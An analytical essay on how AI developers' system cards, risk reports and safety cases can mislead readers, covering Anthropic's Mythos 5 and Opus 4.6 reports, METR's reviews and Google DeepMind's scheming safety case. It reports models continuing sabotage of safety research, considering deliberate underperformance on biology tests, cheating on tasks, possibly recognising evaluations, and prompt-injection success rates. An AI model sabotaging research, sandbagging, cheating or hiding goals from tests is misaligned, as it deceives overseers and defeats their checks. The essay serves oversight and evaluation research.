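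Simula also says that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 sabotaged the research in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. But the researchers had given the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage, and measured whether it continued. When AISI tested Mythos 5 without such a record, it never compromised the research. AISI called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use. Simula's summary doesn't mention the record, so its criticism overstates what AISI found.

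Anthropic's own wording, by contrast, understates the behaviour. In a list of key findings, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 will "more readily" continue misconduct of this kind, but it doesn't give the figures there, and it leaves the subject out of the executive summary. It says it does not consider the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous".

The third decline concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Anthropic opens this part of the card by calling Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model". The detailed results, which are for Mythos 5, are more mixed.

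| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, no safeguards | 0.45% | 0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser, safeguards at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Browser, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

(The first row gives the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds. The others give the share of attacks that succeeded. All figures are for models with extended thinking switched on.)

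Mythos 5 was clearly better than Opus 4.8 at coding and computer use, but worse than Mythos Preview. In a browser, with the safeguards that customers had at launch, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, which was also generally available. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's headline is defensible if it describes the model alone, but customers get the model with safeguards.

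Directly below the browser results on page 97, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 did worse than both earlier models. It adds that it had built new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and that it planned to introduce them. Someone who read only the executive summary would have seen the model described as "broadly comparable" to its predecessors in this area, with examples from coding and computer use but no mention of browsers.

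Simula also objects to a safeguard, hidden from users, that made the model less useful for advanced tasks. This criticism was true only briefly. In the version of the card published at launch on June 9, Anthropic did write that its new limits on helping with AI development "will not be visible to the user", but it changed the safeguard on June 11. Blocked requests now go to an Opus model, and people using Anthropic's apps get a notice.

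Simula found that outsiders have similar trouble reproducing OpenAI's and Google's results, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation shows comparable declines in safety. Simula thinks Anthropic discloses more than the other two about how its model compares with competitors and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. But it says Anthropic no longer discloses some details about contamination that it used to.

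### The judgement on biological weapons

Simula mainly criticised how Anthropic reported its results. In September 2026, another outside review examined the reasoning behind a single conclusion in the next card, for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can substitute for the very rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

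The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but they thought the conclusion depended far too much on the opinions of a few people. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who had worked with the model in exercises and found its strategic judgement and ideas lacking. The reviewers noted that some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

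Anthropic's earlier tests of Mythos 5 show how little one can conclude from such small groups. The strongest evidence that this model might have CB-2 capabilities came from six two-person teams that planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Anthropic reports that two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and takes this as a sign that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

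But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take first and second place by luck alone one time in five:

$$\frac{3}{6}\times\frac{2}{5}=\frac{1}{5}$$

With only six teams, the order could easily change if Anthropic repeated the exercise. All six teams also had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Here the results from the small sample suggested danger, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models.

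The reviewers also suspected that one automated test of Mythos 5.1 had underestimated it. The test involved predicting how well RNA sequences would work and designing better ones. People taking it had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour limit, a powerful chip and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the people had received 2 to 10 times more resources, because a million tokens cost about $50 and a suitable researcher earns roughly $150 to $250 an hour. (On those figures alone it would be 6 to 15 times, ignoring the cost of the chip.)

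Money is a rough way of comparing a person with a model, but the reviewers' worry that the test budget was too small is reasonable. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 more time, twice as many tokens and eight marked attempts by an earlier model to learn from, it did better on most measures of the same task. If a model's score is still rising as its budget grows, a test with a small budget doesn't show the limit of what it can do. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to increase the budget, publish scores for several budgets, or explain why it had chosen this one.

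A higher score might not have changed the verdict. Mythos 5 had already matched top human candidates on this task in June, but Anthropic still put it below the threshold because of other weaknesses.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model for some other risks. Outsiders have taken part in Anthropic's biological tests before. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, ran a panel that tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5. But taking part in a test does not require outsiders to judge whether all the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewers suggested that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should see the unpublished data, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

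The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic shouldn't make anyone much more confident that Anthropic was right, because they had only the public evidence. They could check whether the conclusion followed from what Anthropic had chosen to publish, but not what it had left out. METR can sometimes check what was left out when it reviews a risk report.

### Weak tests, overlapping tests and earlier versions

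The headline for the browser results was milder than the data, but a headline can also be harsher. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk for persuasion. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that OpenAI had found the model's voice low-risk, while its text had only "marginally" crossed from low into medium. OpenAI gave the whole model the higher rating, so someone who remembered only the label would be slightly more worried than the results justified.

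Even an accurate headline result can mislead if it comes from a weak test. In the executive summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic highlights the Gray Swan benchmark, on which Mythos 5 got the best result so far. But Claude models had scored close to the maximum on this test for several releases. Later in the card, Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The model almost always resisted those attacks, but nearly 30% of the attacks in the browser test succeeded against it when it had no safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps reporting the benchmark for consistency with earlier cards. It also says it hasn't found a good replacement for comparing models from different companies and is working on harder tests.

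A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring, but it is a mistake to treat it as proof that the model can't do something. Anthropic avoided this mistake at least once. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the lower score to the new model's shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earned marks, and didn't conclude that the model was less capable.

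The model may also perform below its ability on purpose. Anthropic ran these tests on a version trained to help with everything, but found that on a small fraction of the biology tasks it still considered refusing or deliberately underperforming. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Many good results can come from what is essentially one test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was the best model, or statistically tied with the best, on all 15 measures of how well it follows its "constitution", the document describing how Claude should behave. A single older model, Claude Opus 4.7, conducted about 1,000 conversations with each model and then graded every conversation on all 15 measures. If Opus 4.7 is too generous to models that reason as it does, all 15 scores will be too high. As with the five safety tests that shared a flaw, these results together are little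 more evidence than one result would be.

Anthropic discusses this problem in the card and doesn't consider it a large cause of the high scores. Opus 4.7 was also one of the models being compared and didn't rank itself above Mythos 5, which is somewhat reassuring.

A system card can use the same claim as evidence on several subjects. In the GPT-5 card, Khuu and colleagues found seven claims that each served as evidence for the same eight requirements, including resistance to misuse, privacy and refusal to help with violent attacks. If one of these claims were wrong, the evidence for all eight requirements would be weaker.

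The results may also describe a slightly different model from the one the developer released. Experts who tested how much Mythos 5 could help with biological weapons generally used an earlier version that didn't refuse harmful requests. Removing the refusals is sensible, since the aim is to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic describes this earlier version as "representative" in the main text, but says in a footnote three pages before that it "did not directly compare" the two versions and expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is probably right, but a reader who missed the footnote might take it for a finding.

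Developers sometimes describe the wrong test as well as the wrong model. On June 25, Anthropic corrected its description of a benchmark called BenchCAD, which had included a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it produced the published scores. The mistake had little to do with safety. But a reader who took the detailed description as a sign of careful work would have been reassured by a false detail, and could not have known until Anthropic disclosed the error.

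### In defence of detailed cards

Critics found nearly all of these faults because the developer had published the data. Simula learned about the browser attacks and the sabotage results from Anthropic's card, which also quoted AISI's conclusions, including the unflattering ones. If Anthropic had published a five-page card with its headline and the Gray Swan score, it would probably have received less criticism, and readers would have known less about the model.

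Detail can also show what makes a system safe. Samadi notes that when a developer reports only how a model performs with safeguards, readers may credit the model for what the safeguards did. Anthropic reported its prompt injection results with and without safeguards, which shows that Fable 5 depends heavily on them when it uses a browser. This is useful to know in case the safeguards fail.

A card that OpenAI published in November 2026 is probably the clearest recent example of disclosure working well. It covers a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Technology companies, charities and investigators use such classifiers to find previously unidentified images, but the makers of these tools had published very little about how well they work.

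Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised the card even though it showed a racial gap in the classifier's performance. The classifier's main signal caught only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find out why and demonstrate an improvement. But they credit the company for revealing the gap, because other developers don't publish cards for their classifiers and nobody can tell whether theirs are any better.

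They think companies avoid this kind of openness partly for fear of criticism and lawsuits. They also explain what people can do with the figures. An organisation that knows how often the classifier misses images can decide how sensitive to make it and when to have a person check. Researchers and funders can see which problems need work.

This example carries over only partly to frontier models. The evaluators knew which images showed abuse, so they could count the mistakes, and a 61.3% detection rate is easy to understand. There is no such figure for the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe.

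Disclosure also helps only if people notice the disclosed information and give it enough weight. Among auditors reviewing the company where fraud had occurred, those who wrote the longest memos were the least worried, even though they recorded the most bad news.

Developers could help by putting their worst result for each risk beside the best one in the summary. Anthropic did roughly this for self-harm, and could have done it for the browser attacks with one more sentence.

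## What did outside reviewers find in AI risk reports and a safety case?

Outside reviewers have agreed with an AI developer's conclusion but found that its report didn't support that conclusion. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low, but by the third review it thought Anthropic's report had not shown this. In April 2026, a separate team judged that Google DeepMind's evidence only weakly supported the broad claims in a safety case.

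The reviews show how much support careful experts, some with access to unpublished material, found in each document. Nobody measured how confident other readers were, so the reviews can't show directly that anyone was overconfident.

METR rated every major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it, based on evidence in the report "or from other sources". METR could therefore agree with a claim even when it thought Anthropic had argued for it badly.

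### A pilot report that mostly held up

In its pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen and gave three general reasons for thinking them unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

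In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. It considered the combined evidence for the most important parts rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's main reservation was about the model's written reasoning, in which Anthropic had found few signs of bad motives. METR pointed out that a model might learn during training not to write such thoughts down, in which case their absence would be weak evidence of good motives. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given its experience with earlier models and the limits of this one.

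Anthropic showed METR material that the public didn't see, including the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for expressing misaligned thoughts in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to stop expressing those thoughts.

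In its first reply to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of the report. An outsider could not have discovered this by reading the original report more carefully, because Anthropic itself didn't know. METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

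An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. Anthropic had fixed many of the missing issues in its report and answered others in conversation or in writing.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that METR and the internal reviewers "ultimately endorse" the company's risk assessment but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. That was a fair summary in October. Even a reader who remembered only the word "endorse" would have been roughly right, because METR agreed with the conclusion and mostly thought that Anthropic had justified it.

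### Tests that the model might recognise

The argument that a model is too limited to do much damage weakens as the model improves. In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours. Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible.

METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed with this rating in March but thought several of the claims supporting it were weak. METR was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

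METR had two major objections. One was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including ones designed to tempt a misaligned model into misbehaving, and METR expected models could recognise these as artificial. Good behaviour in these scenarios was therefore not very informative until Anthropic had studied how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test and whether this changed its behaviour.

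This is the flaw shared by the five safety tests in the earlier example. METR argued that Anthropic hadn't done the work needed to rule out the possibility that Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests. METR did not show that this had happened.

METR also knew of some misbehaviour, none of it very severe, that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR's examples of clearly misaligned behaviour include cheating on its own tasks, where it found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and 5 by the previous model, Opus 4.5. These numbers don't prove that Opus 4.6 cheats more, because METR used different equipment and methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

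The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in May.

For the March review, Anthropic again shared the full report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. It also shared a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and METR thought publishing them would not have helped the public much. The answers to its questions influenced its conclusions more, though not all in the same direction.

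Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught. Someone with only the public report could not have made either adjustment.

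Anthropic also told METR that an automated check for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks. Staff had looked over those tasks by hand, and they didn't seem more worrying than the others. This and other information about the check led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review. In a second review with the same title, covering the revised report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Both major objections remained, because Anthropic would have had to run more experiments to meet them.

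### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's third review, in May 2026, covered about five pages on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The risk is that AI systems could speed up progress in a technical field so much that they upset the balance of power between countries or, if they had dangerous goals of their own, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low".

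METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it couldn't automate AI research, and the risk of it automating research in any field was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of the tests that might have settled the first claim, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its own staff.

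The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then wrote in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

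One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

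METR had made this mistake itself two months earlier, even though it already distrusted the survey. In its March review, it objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result because five people had first answered differently. But it also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, presumably because Anthropic's published account implied this. It learned about the missing answer only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-up.

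One missing answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. The wording of the question was a bigger problem, since the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 45% chance and one who thought there was a 0.1% chance would both have ticked it. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

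More respondents would not have fixed this, because even a thousand people ticking "<50%" would leave the same range of possible chances. The sample of 16 was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty ($0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$). METR treated the sample size as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one, which seems right. It suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

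The survey's framing may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Its title named the danger level, and a bold statement at the top told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these minor issues too, and had no evidence of how much difference they made.

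The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question but given answers that were too reassuring, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

Even honest answers to a neutral question might have been weak evidence. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it could do.

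METR found gaps in the rest of the argument too. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right, but said Anthropic should argue for it. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research.

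Anthropic also made a stronger claim in the Risk Report's summary than in the section METR reviewed. In the summary, it wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key fields. In the section, it claimed only that the model was not at, or very close to, that point, which could be true even if the model was fairly close.

For this review, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document containing an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results from monitoring whether the company's own research was speeding up. Anthropic also sent examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR said this information was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but that it still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to conclude that the risk was very low.

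METR expected Anthropic to respond by disclosing the missing answer and describing the improvements to the software around the model as "modest". METR wrote an updated review on that assumption, dropping one significant issue and one minor issue. It no longer had any complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it still thought the evidence was inadequate, because neither change added anything to what was known about Opus 4.6.

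### What "METR agrees" leaves out

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports of it automating any important field of research. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

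A reviewer can therefore agree with a conclusion without finding that the evidence offered supports it. If someone says a bridge is safe because the mayor likes it, an engineer who has inspected the bridge can agree that it is safe without finding that reason any more convincing. METR was in roughly the engineer's position in May, although Anthropic offered much better evidence than a mayor's opinion.

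METR's ratings of Anthropic's main conclusion in each review don't make this difference easy to see.

| Review | Information | Reasoning | Conclusion | METR's view of the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agree | Rigorous enough in total |
| March 2026 | Sufficient | Significant issue | Agree | Several subclaims weak |
| May 2026 (updated) | Sufficient | Significant issue | Agree | Inadequate |

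(In October METR used the label "non-critical" for what it later called significant issues.)

The middle three columns make the October report look worst and the other two equally good, but METR's written verdicts suggest the opposite trend. This is because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR doubt the main conclusion. In May, METR had evidence for that conclusion from elsewhere, so even serious flaws in Anthropic's argument couldn't make METR doubt it. METR said that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and called some of the issues critical if the answers weren't good enough.

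A reader who sees only "METR agrees" may assume METR checked Anthropic's evidence and found it convincing. They may then trust the next report that uses a staff survey in the same way.

Readers may also count some evidence twice. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts at even odds that the risk is very low. Months of uneventful public use multiply the odds by 4, METR's own tests multiply them by 2, and Anthropic's survey barely changes them. If the tests and the public record are independent, the odds should come to about 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. But a reader who already knows about the public record has moved to 4 to 1. If they then treat METR's agreement as new evidence and multiply the odds by 8, they reach 32 to 1, or about 97%. METR's agreement was partly based on the public record, so this reader has counted that record twice and puts the chance that the claim is false at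 1 in 33 instead of 1 in 9.

Much of the outside evidence also didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of public use can reassure people about Opus 4.6 in May, but they can't help anyone decide whether to release it in February, or whether a company can safely use a model only internally. For those decisions, the evidence available beforehand has to be good enough, and METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't.

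By the time METR finished, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's separate risk document on that model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is dated April 7, almost three weeks before METR sent Anthropic its final review. METR stated in a footnote that its conclusions did not apply to Mythos Preview, but someone who heard in May that METR considered the risk very low could easily have missed this.

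Uneventful public use is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed within months and said so. The lack of such reports is fairly strong evidence that it can't. In March, METR said that weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities had made it more confident about sabotage too. But a model hiding its goals would probably also get through a few weeks without a major incident, so the lack of incidents should count for much less.

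METR's agreement still has value, because its staff had tested the model, read unpublished material and spent weeks questioning Anthropic. For someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is likely to automate research and cause a catastrophe, METR's opinion is probably better evidence than Anthropic's report.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both the March and the May reviews, so readers might worry that it could suppress a bad one. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. It also let METR publish the May review, which was fairly unflattering. METR wants developers in future to be able to remove only sensitive information. The question of what access and independence reviewers need extends well beyond these three cases.

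### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with much less help from the developer. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

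Google DeepMind's argument has a simple structure. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the best humans, and the other is basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, so it can't cause severe harm. In symbols, with $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness:

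$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

If the two premises are true, the conclusion follows. The reviewers doubted both premises, and they also couldn't tell exactly what the conclusion meant.

Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought that, without a consensus in society, Google DeepMind had to say what scale of harm it meant. To continue, they chose their own definition: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

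The definition of severe harm matters because the same argument could be sound for one threshold and unsound for another. A model might need extraordinary stealth to threaten humanity's survival but much less to cause a billion dollars in damage. Two readers could both be confident that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm" but mean quite different things by it.

The reviewers gave two examples of great damage that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though this is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both examples count against the headline claim, which covers severe harm of any kind. They count less against the narrower argument about scheming that Google DeepMind makes in the text,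 because both were accidents and involved no hidden plan.

### Labels that promised more than the sources

Some of the evidence was weaker than Google DeepMind claimed. The company said that "expert consensus" supported the need for at least basic situational awareness, and cited two sources. The reviewers found that one describes how a model might deceive its developers, which supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other explains why awareness matters for deception, but also discusses ways for AI to go wrong that don't involve any.

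Google DeepMind cited three more papers on how much situational awareness a model would need to cause severe harm, but these didn't settle the question either. The reviewers concluded that the sources showed, at most, that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, not that "basic" awareness is the right minimum for severe harm.

In the other, starker example, Google DeepMind claimed that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph that they called an intuitive analogy. It said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that an AI under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill.

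These are good examples of how a document's format could make a reader too confident. In a diagram of an argument, a box marked "expert consensus" looks like solid support, and few readers will look up the papers behind it. The reviewers did, and found the claim weaker than it looked. But they didn't test whether other readers had been misled.

The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results supported each claim, using a five-step scale of strong support, moderate support, weak support, neutral, and evidence against the claim.

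| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth in these tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the kind of awareness these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The narrow claims are about what happened in the tests, but Google DeepMind's conclusion depended on the broad claims about what the model could do in practice. The test results weakly supported the broad claims, so they should have made a reader slightly more confident that the model couldn't scheme successfully.

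The rating on awareness was weak partly because the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven were variations on the same puzzle, so the reviewers did not count them as eleven separate pieces of evidence. A model could also fail the puzzle because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, even if it was quite aware of its situation. And the tests mostly involved a single session, while a model in real use might have a memory and learn about its surroundings over time.

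These ratings are informed opinions, and another pair of experts might have rated the same tests differently. The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective.

### Praise, and a question of purpose

The reviewers praised the safety case's clear main claim, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model had good intentions. They commended Google DeepMind for publishing the tests and for being unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of the reasons to doubt it. They also said that the gaps in the safety case reflected the state of the whole field.

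Google DeepMind's openness made the reviewers' job easier. They listed 20 specific doubts about the logic of the argument and noted that Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them. For example, it had pointed out that its tests might be too specific and that it had few human results to compare with the model's. But it still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without saying how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. Readers might be reassured that the developer had thought of so many problems, even though it hadn't solved them.

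The reviewers were unsure from Google DeepMind's documents whether the company had relied on the safety case for its deployment decision. The company cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it had relied on it. But in its safety framework, published later, it described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes for the safety case, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an example for other developers and heading off regulation.

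The reviewers chose to judge the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, which are much stricter than those for research. This may be unfair if Google DeepMind meant it as research, since a research paper can reasonably present an incomplete argument and invite others to improve it. But readers who see the safety case cited in the model card can't easily tell that it might be only an experiment, and they may trust it as much as one that had to pass an approval process.

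The reviewers were also trying, as Leveson recommends, to show that the model was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three arguments for why the safety case didn't justify its conclusion. This is a good way to find problems, but people who look for problems will find some in a sound case too, so the number of objections is weak evidence of how bad the case was.

The list would probably have been shorter if the reviewers had had more contact with Google DeepMind. METR dropped or downgraded several of its objections after Anthropic supplied more information, and Google DeepMind might have been able to explain, for instance, which staff would use the model and who would oversee it. But it could not have explained away the problem with its sources, because anyone can read the two papers cited for "expert consensus" and see what they support.

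## Does stating confidence as a number help?

Stating confidence as a number can show readers how quickly small doubts add up across a long document. But the methods for calculating that number sometimes give absurd results, and the people who propose these methods haven't shown that using them makes reviewers' own confidence more accurate.

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that a decision-maker also needs to know how confident to be that the statement is true. Otherwise a reader may treat it as certain when the people who wrote the safety case would have said it was 80% likely to be true.

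If a weather forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in this one. People who write safety cases have no such record to take a percentage from, because they hardly ever learn whether they were right.

Still, a percentage reveals differences that a broad category hides, as the lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey did.

### How Barrett and colleagues get a number

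*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Someone then estimates how likely each small claim is to be true given its evidence, and the method combines these probabilities step by step up to the main claim.

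For the estimates, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. They didn't have access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy a role such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process has four steps:

1. Each "expert" reads a description of an event and gives a probability from 0% to 100% that it will happen.
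2. If the answers are close together (a standard deviation below 10 percentage points), the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the experts see the previous answers and try again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average, in which the experts whose answers changed least between rounds count most.

The last step is questionable, because an expert who never changes their mind isn't necessarily right.

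The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts. They then asked it about eight defeaters (specific reasons for doubt) in a template for a safety case on cyberattacks. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a system down, and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around the tests. The other six answers were between 62% and 73%.

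When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points. The researchers count this consistency as an advantage because outsiders can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model may share a blind spot, and would then give the same wrong answer every time.

The researchers assumed the inputs for their worked example of combining probabilities, rather than taking them from the panel. The claim in the example is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and switch the model off within one. The claim also depends on the quality of the evidence for each step and on having no delay between steps, which makes seven elements. With probabilities of 60% to 90% for these elements,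 confidence in the claim was only 17%. To reach 95%, each element would have to be about 99.3% certain.

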